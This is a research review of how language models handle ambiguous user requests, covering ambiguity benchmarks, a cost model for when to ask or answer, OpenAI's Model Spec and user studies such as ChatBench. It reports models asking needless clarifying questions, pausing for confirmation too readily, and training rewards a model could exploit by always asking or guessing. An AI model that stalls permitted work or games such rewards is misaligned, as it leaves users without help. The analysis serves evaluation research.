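An LLM judge missed many of the errors. Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the data and the answers from the experiment with vague labels, but didn't tell it which reading the user meant. It identified 23 of 44 answers that mislabeled a figure. With a description of what each field measured, it identified 40. But it still passed 42 of 52 answers that were based on a reading the user didn't mean and didn't mention that the question was open to others. Giving the judge an answer for every reading might solve this, though the researchers didn't test it.

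One tested prompt made a small model, gpt-oss-20b, compare the data with the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but plainly correct ones fell from 11 to none, and questions to the user rose from 1 to 33. Only the controls, which used fully labelled data, showed that the model also asked when it had no need to, in 21 of 53 cases.

A language model also scored the answers in the experiment with vague labels. A person with financial training checked 50 answers and agreed closely with the model on which were wrong (kappa 0.90). The study covers one type of product in one country and doesn't measure how often real users leave these details out.

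### When people disagree about what is ambiguous

Tax law can settle which readings of a financial question exist, but most subjects have no such authority. For *CLAMBER*, five language experts checked every item, discussed disagreements and discarded items on which they still differed. Two of the researchers then checked 400 of the remaining items and judged 92.4% of the labels correct. Discarding disputed questions makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier than real use, where users ask those questions too.

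High agreement alone is weak evidence that the labels are good. In *MARCH* (2025), a test of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, five people judged whether 60 items were ambiguous and agreed 97.8% of the time. But Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two people, was only 0.59. Nearly all the items had the same label, so people would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance. A check of the labels should include about as many clear questions as ambiguous ones, in mixed order.

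Disagreement between people also affects models' scores. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and people sorted texts into categories. Agreement between the models and a person averaged about 0.89 on texts that two other people had sorted the same way, and 0.66 on texts they had sorted differently. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the disputed texts. A test with many disputed items will therefore make models look less accurate and less stable than they would on a test without them.

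*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that the reason for a disagreement matters as well as its size. Two people may disagree because one made a mistake or because the text has two readings. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) gives evidence for the second explanation in tests of whether one sentence contradicts another. For example, "A man is playing the guitar in a park" contradicts "A man is playing the guitar at home" only if both are about the same man at the same time. People disagreed more when the sentences didn't make this clear.

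Context can resolve an ambiguity. The short Harry Potter question is clear if the user has just been discussing the London premiere. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" has one answer once the date is known, but AmbigQA lists three, for different years. A label therefore applies to a question in a particular context, and the tester should record the date, the country and any earlier messages that the label depends on.

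Facts about a question's subject affect a model differently from facts about the user. Wikipedia pages helped AmbigQA's annotators find extra readings. When Su and Cardie gave GPT-4o such pages, the share of ambiguous questions it recognised fell from 80% to 62%, while the share of clear questions it recognised rose from 38% to 64%. The model seems to have treated the pages as a sign that the question was answerable, although they didn't show what the user meant.

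A practical approach is to have at least two people independently list the possible readings of each question, given the same context. Comparing their lists shows whether they disagree about the facts or about which readings are reasonable, or whether one of them missed a reading. The tester can then correct factual errors and add missed readings. Questions they still disagree on should go in a separate group with its own score, because either answering or asking for clarification may be acceptable.

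### Ambiguity relative to a model

Tang and colleagues argue that the right response also depends on what the model knows. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has no alternative to offer. They therefore distinguish between the ambiguity in the world and the ambiguity that a particular model can act on:

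W(x) = all answers y for which p\*(y | x) > 0

M(x) = all answers y in W(x) for which p(y | x) > 0

Here x is the question, p\* is the probability of each answer according to an ideal source that knows all the facts, and p is the probability the model assigns to each answer. In practice, "greater than zero" means "not negligible", because a model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The question is ambiguous in the world if W(x) contains at least two answers, and ambiguous for the model if M(x) does. Tang and colleagues say that a model should decline if M(x) is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask for clarification if it contains more.

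Their method for estimating M(x), CircleClar, needs only the model's replies. The model lists all plausible answers six times, and the software combines the lists. For each answer, the model writes a disambiguated question that should lead to it, then answers that question ten times. The method keeps an answer if it is the most common reply and the following share is at least 60%:

Recovery rate = replies that match the original answer / all replies to the disambiguated question

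Suppose a model lists both actors. It writes a question about the 1967 film and answers "Sterling Holloway" nine times out of ten, so the method keeps Holloway. But it answers "Scarlett Johansson" to the question about the 2016 film only four times out of ten, so the method drops her.

To score the method, the researchers gave each model the human-written disambiguated questions and recorded which answers it reliably got right. On AmbigQA-HQ, CircleClar matched GPT-5.4-mini's recorded answers with an F1 of 74 out of 100, compared with 64 for the best rival method. For GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 69 and the best rival scored 78. Asking GPT-5.5 once for a list of plausible answers scored 68, so CircleClar's extra steps added almost nothing for the stronger model. The comparison may slightly favour CircleClar, because the researchers used a stricter form of CircleClar's own recovery test to decide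 what each model knew.

There is a good case for keeping human labels as the main standard. A user who means the 1967 film and gets "Scarlett Johansson" has the wrong answer, whatever the model knows. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film would be right to give that answer without comment. The less a model knows, the fewer questions count as ambiguous for it, so the test would differ from model to model. A model may also know that there are two films without knowing both actors, and it could then still ask which film the user means. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out such cases. They also needed human-written readings and answers to test their method.

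Measuring what a model knows still helps explain its failures. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4.1 answered 55% of the disambiguated questions correctly without reference material, but it got every version right for only 21% of the ambiguous questions. It also almost never asked for clarification in ordinary question answering. When a model answers an ambiguous question without mentioning the ambiguity, a tester can look for the cause by asking it both disambiguated versions. If the model reliably gets both right, it knew the alternative and failed to mention it. If it gets only one right, it may not know the other answer, and a search tool may help more than an instruction to ask clarifying questions.

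## Judging whether a model should answer, ask or give several answers

When a user hasn't said which reading of a question they mean, how a model should respond is still an open question even if it has the right answer to each reading. It can respond in five ways, which the table illustrates with the question "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?"

| Response | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
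| Answer one reading silently | "16 November 2001." | Full credit if the user meant the cinema release, a penalty if not |
| Answer and state the assumption | "Assuming you mean the cinema release, 16 November 2001." | The same, but with a smaller penalty, because the user can see the mismatch |
| Cover several readings | "It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November." | Full credit if each date is right and goes with the right event, minus a little for length |
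| Ask | "Do you mean the London premiere or the cinema release?" | The score of the answer that follows the user's reply, minus a cost for the delay |
| Decline | "I can't tell which date you need." | No credit and no penalty |

To apply these scores, the tester has to decide what the user meant. The simplest way is to run each question once per reading, treating that reading as the intended one. If the model answers "16 November 2001" without saying which reading it assumed, it gets credit in one run and a penalty in the other. If the model asks for clarification, a simulated user can reply with the intended reading, such as "the premiere", and the tester scores the next answer.

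A person should also read the clarifying questions, because a simulated user will supply the missing detail even when the question doesn't indicate what is missing. "Could you give me more details?" doesn't help a real user who doesn't know that the film had two dates. Some replies combine an answer with a question, such as "16 November 2001, or did you mean the London premiere?" A user who meant the cinema release can ignore the question, so the tester should score the reply as a stated assumption.

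A model can make two opposite mistakes, and the tester needs a rate for each:

Missed ambiguity = ambiguous questions answered silently / all ambiguous questions

Needless asking = clear questions on which the model asks / all clear questions

Suppose a model asks for clarification on 80% of ambiguous questions and 20% of clear ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, it makes the right choice 80% of the time. But if only 100 of every 1,000 questions from real users are ambiguous, it will ask 80 useful clarifying questions and 180 needless ones, so more than two-thirds will waste the user's time.

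### A rule for when to ask

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost L. Asking costs c, which covers the user's time and annoyance, and the likeliest reading has probability p. If the model answers that reading silently, or asks and then answers correctly, the expected values are:

Value of answering = p − (1 − p)L

Value of asking = 1 − c

Asking is therefore better when:

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

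The threshold is the probability of guessing the wrong reading (1 − p) times the loss from a wrong guess (1 + L), which is the missed point for a right answer plus the penalty. With L = 0.5, the threshold is 0.45 when p = 0.7 and 0.075 when p = 0.95. If a clarifying question reduces the benefit to the user by a fifth of the value of a right answer (c = 0.2), the model should ask in the first case and answer in the second.

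This assumes that the user gives a useful reply and that the model then answers the clarified question correctly. If these have probabilities u and a, the threshold becomes u × a × (1 − p)(1 + L). GPT-4.1 got only 55% of Su and Cardie's disambiguated questions right. With a = 0.55 and u = 1, the threshold at p = 0.7 falls from 0.45 to about 0.25. A model has less reason to ask which date the user wants if it would probably get either date wrong.

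The model also has other options. If it covers every reading, the value is 1 − k, where k is the cost of the longer answer. Covering both readings is therefore better than asking whenever k is smaller than c. If the model states its assumption, the extra words cost s. A user who meant something else notices with probability n and corrects the model at a cost of r:

Value of stating the assumption = 1 − s − (1 − p)[nr + (1 − n)(1 + L)]

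The table compares the options for the film question and for a payment in which a user with two contacts named Alex tells an agent to "send the deposit to Alex". The agent can't recover money sent to the wrong Alex, so L is 5 and noticing the mistake afterwards doesn't help (n = 0). The other values are invented but plausible: c = 0.2, k = 0.05, s = 0.02, r = 0.2 and, for the film, L = 0.5 and n = 0.8.

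| Response | Film, p = 0.7 | Film, p = 0.95 | Payment, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or act silently | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| State the assumption | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Cover both readings | 0.95 | 0.95 | Not possible |
| Ask | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is never the best choice for the film, because the model can give both dates in one sentence. It is the best choice for the payment, even though the agent is 95% sure. Asking would also be a good choice for a long report that could go in two directions, because writing both versions makes k large.

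A tester can estimate p by asking the people who typed the questions what they meant. L and c are harder to measure and differ between users, so it is worth checking whether doubling or halving them changes the ranking of models.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, without putting numbers on either. It should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task and say what other information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

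Most of OpenAI's examples fit the rule. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for the city in New York, because that reading is much more likely, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", several readings are plausible, so the model should ask which team or cover them all. If it remembers that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, p rises and it should simply answer. If a developer wants a program translated and asks for "only valid javascript code", the model shouldn't ask a question, because that could break the software that receives the reply. OpenAI's sample answer states the assumption in a comment inside the code. If a user wants old emails deleted, L is high, so the model should propose archiving them and wait for approval.

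In its Valentine's card example, OpenAI wants the model to ask about tone and shared memories, and marks a generic card as a violation. But a short draft followed by a question would also follow OpenAI's advice to try first, so two testers could reasonably score that response differently.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that gets an ambiguous question should cover the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The rule sets the same order for short factual answers.

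Many of the new examples concern what the model already knows about the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user wants a marketing plan and has mentioned a group of three restaurants in earlier conversations. The model should use those names without asking which business the user means. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports another in which the model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, but states these assumptions so the user can correct them.

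The model should ask when a remembered fact could matter a lot and the user may not expect the model to use it. In one example thezvi quotes, a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before placing the order, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI counts both ignoring the allergy and silently adding the note as mistakes.

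The newest models may sometimes pause too readily. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI warns developers in its guide that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests prompts that instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. Under these prompts, the model should stop only if it is blocked, the task grows a great deal or the user has to decide something, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Developers can also let the model ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This makes c smaller because the whole task no longer has to wait for the user's reply.

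These documents describe an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely models follow the Model Spec, but anyone testing a particular product still has to check how the model behaves on that product's own questions.

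### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie compared how models answer a question with how they classify it when asked whether it is ambiguous. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA. People had labelled 575 of these ambiguous and 425 clear, and the ambiguous ones came with 2,460 disambiguated versions. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, classified each as ambiguous or not. A small model, GPT-5 nano, then judged whether each answer contained a clarifying question. The table shows the results for models given no supporting documents. Its fourth column averages the second and third.

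| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clear questions recognised | Average | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 48% | 62% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61% | 59% | 60% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 38% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60% | 51% | 56% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 94% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 40% | 52% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
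| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 70% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 38% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 32% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 37% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

No model asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its answers. Claude Haiku asked most often, but it did so about equally often for clear and ambiguous questions, so its questions are not evidence that it detected the ambiguity.

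Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence that they recognise it is weak. A model that labelled questions at random, or called every question ambiguous, would average 50% in the fourth column. The ten models average 56%, and the best reach 62%. Errors in AmbigQA's labels probably lower these figures somewhat, but most of the models seem to call questions ambiguous readily when someone raises the possibility.

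These models rarely asked questions, but the researchers had told them to answer directly, which discourages asking. The results don't show how often the models left the user unaware of the ambiguity, because the judge recorded refusals, questions and answers, but not whether an answer covered several readings or stated an assumption. In the film example, the judge would count "It premiered on 4 November and opened on 16 November" as a plain answer, although it is the best response.

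The judge's labels are also inconsistent. The judge labelled GPT-4.1 as answering 99.5% of the clear questions and never refusing or asking anything, but it labelled only 93.4% of those responses as answers without a refusal or question. Under the judge's instructions, the two figures should be equal. The six-point gap is larger than any asking rate in the table, so small differences between models mean little.

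When the researchers supplied Wikipedia passages, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and Claude Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Part of this decline is an improvement, since Haiku's needless clarifying questions fell even more, from 5.4% to 0.5%, though Su and Cardie treat it as a further failure to show uncertainty. The models also became slightly better at telling clear and ambiguous questions apart, and the ten-model average in the fourth column rose from 56% to 60%.

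All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The paper's text names Claude 3.5 models, but an appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models from September and October 2025, so it isn't certain which produced the results above. Yadav and colleagues' test of current models on Indian funds had more favourable results, but the data given to the models showed that two plans existed, whereas a model answering an AmbigQA question without documents has to remember the alternatives.

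### When the user replies

A clarifying question is useful only if the model handles the reply well. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,120 short conversations. They are based on 1,020 ambiguous requests, 85 of each of twelve kinds, written by language models or taken from earlier tests such as CLAMBER. Each request leads to six conversations, which differ in how a simulated user responds to a clarifying question. The user gives a precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply, or refuses to clarify.

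At each turn, the model had to choose between asking and answering. The right choice at the first turn was always to ask. At the second turn, it was to answer the precise user and the user who refused, and to ask the other four again. The table shows ten models' error rates for this choice at the second turn, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Asked again after a precise reply | Asked again after a refusal | Answered too soon after an unhelpful reply |
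|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 59% | 19% |
| o3 | 44% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 86% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6% | 40% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 56% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 61% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30% | 69% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 51% | 26% |

At the second turn, eight of the ten models asked needlessly more often than they answered too soon, contrary to Luo and colleagues' main conclusion that models consistently ask too little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question in 63% of the conversations where the user had just given a precise reply, but answered too soon in only 6% of those where the reply was unhelpful. The two Qwen models answered too soon more often.

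The first turn supports their conclusion better, since the models answered straight away in 23% of cases on average. But some of these answers were reasonable. The benchmark classifies "Tell me about quantum computing" as a request of unclear scope that needs a clarifying question, although a short overview would satisfy many users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a clarifying question for only 27% of such requests, compared with 98% of those with an unclear goal, such as "Help me write a report". This is arguably good judgment, but it counts against the model on the benchmark. The first turn also includes no clear requests as controls.

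The researchers also report that accuracy falls sharply as conversations get longer, but they seem to have counted a second choice as right only if the first was right too, which makes a fall almost unavoidable. GPT-4.1's reported accuracy drops from 77.7% at the first turn to 56.9% at the second, yet the results by type of user show that it made the right choice 72.1% of the time at the second turn. Multiplying 77.7% by 72.1% gives 56.0%, and the same calculation comes within a percentage point of the reported second-turn figure for all ten models. Llama 3.1 8B chose better at the second turn (71.2%) than at the first (53.4%).

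ClarifyMT-Bench tests only the choice between asking and answering. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well 15 models completed six kinds of generation task, either with full instructions in one message or through a simulated conversation that began with an incomplete request and added details gradually. Average performance was 39% lower in the conversations. A figure in the paper gives the drop as 35%, possibly because it is in percentage points, since a fall from 90 to 55 points is a fall of 39%.

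Laban and Hayashi divide the drop into aptitude (roughly how well a model does in its best runs) and reliability (how little its results vary from run to run). Reliability fell a great deal, and aptitude only somewhat. Models that went wrong early in a conversation tended not to recover.

This affects the choice between asking and stating an assumption, because the rule set a low penalty for corrections. If a wrong start raises that penalty from 0.2 to 0.6, the value of stating the assumption in the first film example falls from 0.84 to 0.75, below the 0.80 for asking. A long program built on a wrong assumption may be harder to correct than a film date.

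Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the cause. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not to a lack of capability. They report that their method for closing this gap significantly reduces the drop in a range of models. The two explanations are more similar than they seem, since Laban and Hayashi had also found that most of the loss was in reliability. If a model can do the task when given the whole request at once, the problem lies in how it handles the conversation.

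A tester can find out which problem a model has by giving it the same details once in a single message and once over several. If it fails both ways, it probably can't do the task. If it fails only over several messages, having it restate the whole request before starting work may help. The models Laban and Hayashi tested all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their simulated users may have corrected mistakes less actively than people would. The size of the drop may therefore be quite different for current models and real users.

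### Making models ask more

Luo and colleagues also tested several ways to improve how models choose between asking and answering. The simplest tells the model to reason step by step. AT-CoT has it identify the kind of ambiguity first, and Intent-Sim takes five samples and uses their similarity to decide whether to ask. Their own method, ClarifyAgent, calls the model five times per decision to extract the known details, guess the type of user, track what is missing, choose an action and write the reply.

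The table gives the two error rates at the second turn. "Missed" is the share of unhelpful replies after which the model answered too soon, and "needless" is the share of precise replies and refusals after which it asked again.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: missed | Llama 3.1 8B: needless | Qwen2.5-7B: missed | Qwen2.5-7B: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 16% | 54% | 56% | 15% |
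| Step by step | 13% | 80% | 38% | 24% |
| Intent-Sim | 17% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| AT-CoT | 17% | 48% | 38% | 31% |
| ClarifyAgent | 2% | 30% | 10% | 15% |

All three simpler methods made Qwen miss fewer necessary questions but ask more needless ones. Llama already asked too much, and two of the methods made it ask far more needless questions while hardly changing how many necessary ones it missed. A tester who counted only missed questions would have called step-by-step reasoning an improvement for both models. Yadav and colleagues' prompt for gpt-oss-20b had the same drawback.

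ClarifyAgent did much better, but it had the advantage of sorting users into the same six types that the researchers used to create the conversations. The type determines the right choice, which is to answer the precise user and the one who refuses, and to ask the rest. A program that identified the type correctly could therefore get a perfect score without interpreting the request. This advantage explains only part of the improvement. Without the step that predicts the type, Qwen still missed only 24% and asked needlessly in 8% of cases, both better than its original figures. But real users don't fall into six known types, so the method needs testing on conversations that its designers didn't generate.

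Training can make a model more likely to answer or more likely to ask, depending on what the trainers reward. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores lower than a question, so the model has no incentive to ask. Su and Cardie suggest rewarding clarifying questions and openly expressed uncertainty. But if every training question is ambiguous, the model can earn that reward by always asking. A safer design mixes clear and ambiguous questions and subtracts L points for each wrong answer and c points for each question the model asks, so that asking scores better on average only when it is the right choice under the rule. The trainers would still need to test the model on new questions, in case it has learned a shortcut.

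The same losses can be used to judge whether a change in prompt is worthwhile. With the values from the first film example, a silent guess where the model should have asked loses 0.25 (0.80 − 0.55), and a needless question loses 0.20. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen's rate of missed questions by 17 percentage points and raised its rate of needless ones by 9. The change is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 29% of the cases the model handles call for a question.

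## Controlled studies of people using language models

The last section's rule used invented values for users' losses. Measuring how much users lose when a model misinterprets them, or when they misinterpret it, requires an experiment with people. The experiment has to use the same tasks as the benchmark, because otherwise a difference between the two results could come from the tasks.

### The same tasks under three conditions

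The basic design has three conditions. The model does each task alone, some people do it without the model, and others do it with the model. Two subtractions then connect the benchmark score to the user:

Gain from the model = people with the model − people alone

Interaction loss = model alone − people with the model

In ChatBench, GPT-4o alone answered 85% of high school maths questions correctly, people alone answered 41%, and people who could consult GPT-4o answered 70%. Access to the model therefore raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points but left it 15 points below the model's own, a gap that a benchmark testing only the model would not measure.

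The researcher should decide at random who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the people who picked it might be more skilled with computers or less sure of the subject, and either difference could change the result.

The results also depend on what people working "alone" are allowed to use. Chang and colleagues gave them no help, while Bean and colleagues let them use any source they liked. The second comparison usually makes the model look less useful, but it is closer to the choice real users have.

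These experiments need many participants. With 600 responses per group and accuracy near 40%, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap requires about 1,500 responses per group. Few companies will collect that many for every new model version, so a user study can check whether a benchmark predicts user results but can't replace the benchmark.

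### ChatBench

Chang and colleagues used 396 MMLU questions, of which 228 were on maths and 84 each on physics and moral judgment. They recruited 650 people for the main study and 160 for two pilots, and collected 7,336 conversations in all. Each participant in the main study answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the models, and either to use it straight away or to try each question themselves first. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

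The researchers tested the models alone in two ways, with 50 runs per question. In the letter-only test, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, it received the question and options without further instructions, and GPT-4o then picked out the answer from its reply. The letter-only scores below come from the version with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and subject | People alone | With the model, straight away | With the model, after trying alone | Model alone, free text | Model alone, letter only |
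|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: elementary maths | 78% | 92% | 90% | 99% | 74% |
| GPT-4o: high school maths | 41% | 70% | 73% | 85% | 49% |
| GPT-4o: college maths | 28% | 52% | 52% | 73% | 44% |
| GPT-4o: physics | 55% | 84% | 84% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o: moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 78% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama: elementary maths | 81% | 86% | 90% | 88% | 43% |
| Llama: high school maths | 45% | 62% | 64% | 64% | 30% |
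| Llama: college maths | 40% | 46% | 48% | 41% | 30% |
| Llama: physics | 46% | 67% | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| Llama: moral scenarios | 79% | 72% | 74% | 49% | 31% |

When the model answered with only a letter, its score differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when it answered in free text. Much of the letter-only error arises because the model can't work out an answer before giving it. Llama's score on elementary maths rose from 43% to 88% when it could write freely. A tester who can't afford a user study can remove about half of the error by scoring free-text answers.

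Free-text scores still exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models were tested alone, but by 9 when people asked the model right away and 5 when they tried the question themselves first. People using GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama scored 6 to 9 points higher than Llama alone.

Chance differences between the groups explain a little of this. People assigned to Llama averaged 58% without help, compared with 55% for those assigned to GPT-4o. If we compare gains over working alone, GPT-4o leads by about 12 points among people who went straight to the model and 9 among those who tried answering on their own first. Both leads are still at most half of its lead in the benchmark.

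The benchmark also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation between the model's free-text accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using the model was about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if they had performed like the model.

Most participants benefited. Among those who tried a question before using the model, it helped correct 54% of wrong answers but led people to change 10% of right answers to wrong ones.

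### What the participants typed

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the sequence assumed in benchmarks, in which the user types a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

To see where errors came from, the researchers looked at conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text runs. There were more than 300 of these conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama.

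| In these failed conversations | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave the right answer, but the user submitted another | 36% | 23% |
| The model gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| The model gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| The user's first real message was not a near-exact rephrasing | 69% | 58% |

Users mainly departed from the original question by asking a related but different one, often without a fact needed to answer it. In one question from the study, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the task is to pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. Someone might shorten this to "which number doesn't round to 500?" Without the four choices, the model could explain rounding correctly but never arrive at 559.

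GPT-4o failed to give the right answer in 64% of the failed conversations, and users had changed the question in 69%. A changed question therefore came before a reply without the right answer in at least 33% and at most 64% of these conversations, which limits how much the changed questions can explain.

Whenever the right answer was missing with GPT-4o, the user could have changed the question, so a faithful rewording may never have caused a failure. With Llama, the right answer was missing in 77% of the failures, but users had changed the question in only 58%. In at least 19% of Llama's failures, then, the right answer was missing after a near-exact rephrasing. The rephrasing may not have caused even these failures, because the user may have left out the answer options, and a model that is right 50 times out of 50 can still fail occasionally.

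The 69% needs to be compared with the share of all conversations that began with a changed question, because many successful ones did too. That share can be as high as 66%, since 34% of all conversations began with a near-exact rephrasing and went on to match the benchmark. Changed questions were therefore probably more common among GPT-4o's failures than among its conversations overall, but perhaps not by much.

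The researchers also disabled copying and pasting on the website, reasoning that people with a question of their own have nothing to paste. But the participants had to retype a finished question shown on the screen, which gave them a reason to shorten it. People asking their own questions might leave things out much more or much less often.

Users' wording sometimes helped. Some people reached the right answer on questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the right answer.

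### Medical advice for the general public

ChatBench participants started with a question that had all the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues gave people a situation instead and left them to decide what to tell the model.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and included irrelevant details like those in real life. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Four other doctors listed the acceptable conditions. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the web) or a control group, which mostly used search engines and health websites. Each group supplied 600 responses. About 100 people dropped out after starting, in similar numbers from every group. Uneven dropout can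 make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

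The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used models, so its success rate was no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in their choices of care, and all of them did better than the 20% expected from guessing. People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions.

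The answers were lost in two stages. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the model was given the whole scenario. Missing information explains some of this 26-point gap. Sixteen of 30 sampled conversations began with a partial description, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

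The models also made mistakes. In two of the sampled conversations, a model wrote mainly about a minor detail, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, a model recommended Australia's emergency number.

The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more, and came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of these were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

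Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. If every participant had described the symptoms perfectly, and the models had therefore mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, a rough calculation at the same ratio suggests that participants would have named one about 48% of the time. The control group may have done roughly as well without a model. For participants to do clearly better than they would with a search engine, the models would also have had to present their suggestions in a way that helped people choose.

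### The two headache messages

The best-known example of a model's sensitivity to wording is that of two participants who got opposite advice from GPT-4o about a brain haemorrhage. Both described a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, GPT-4o told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital and the one with a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

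Bean and colleagues note in the caption to the transcripts that only one of the two participants mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a standard warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so the second message is not a rewording of the first by the definition used here. Each conversation also took place only once, so the difference in replies may be partly due to chance. A good assistant would still have asked how the headache started. The example is therefore better evidence that the model failed to ask a clarifying question than that it is sensitive to paraphrasing.

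### Why an exam score did not predict the results

Bean and colleagues compared participants' accuracy with the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models scored higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. Their exam scores were also a poor guide to where participants would do well. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

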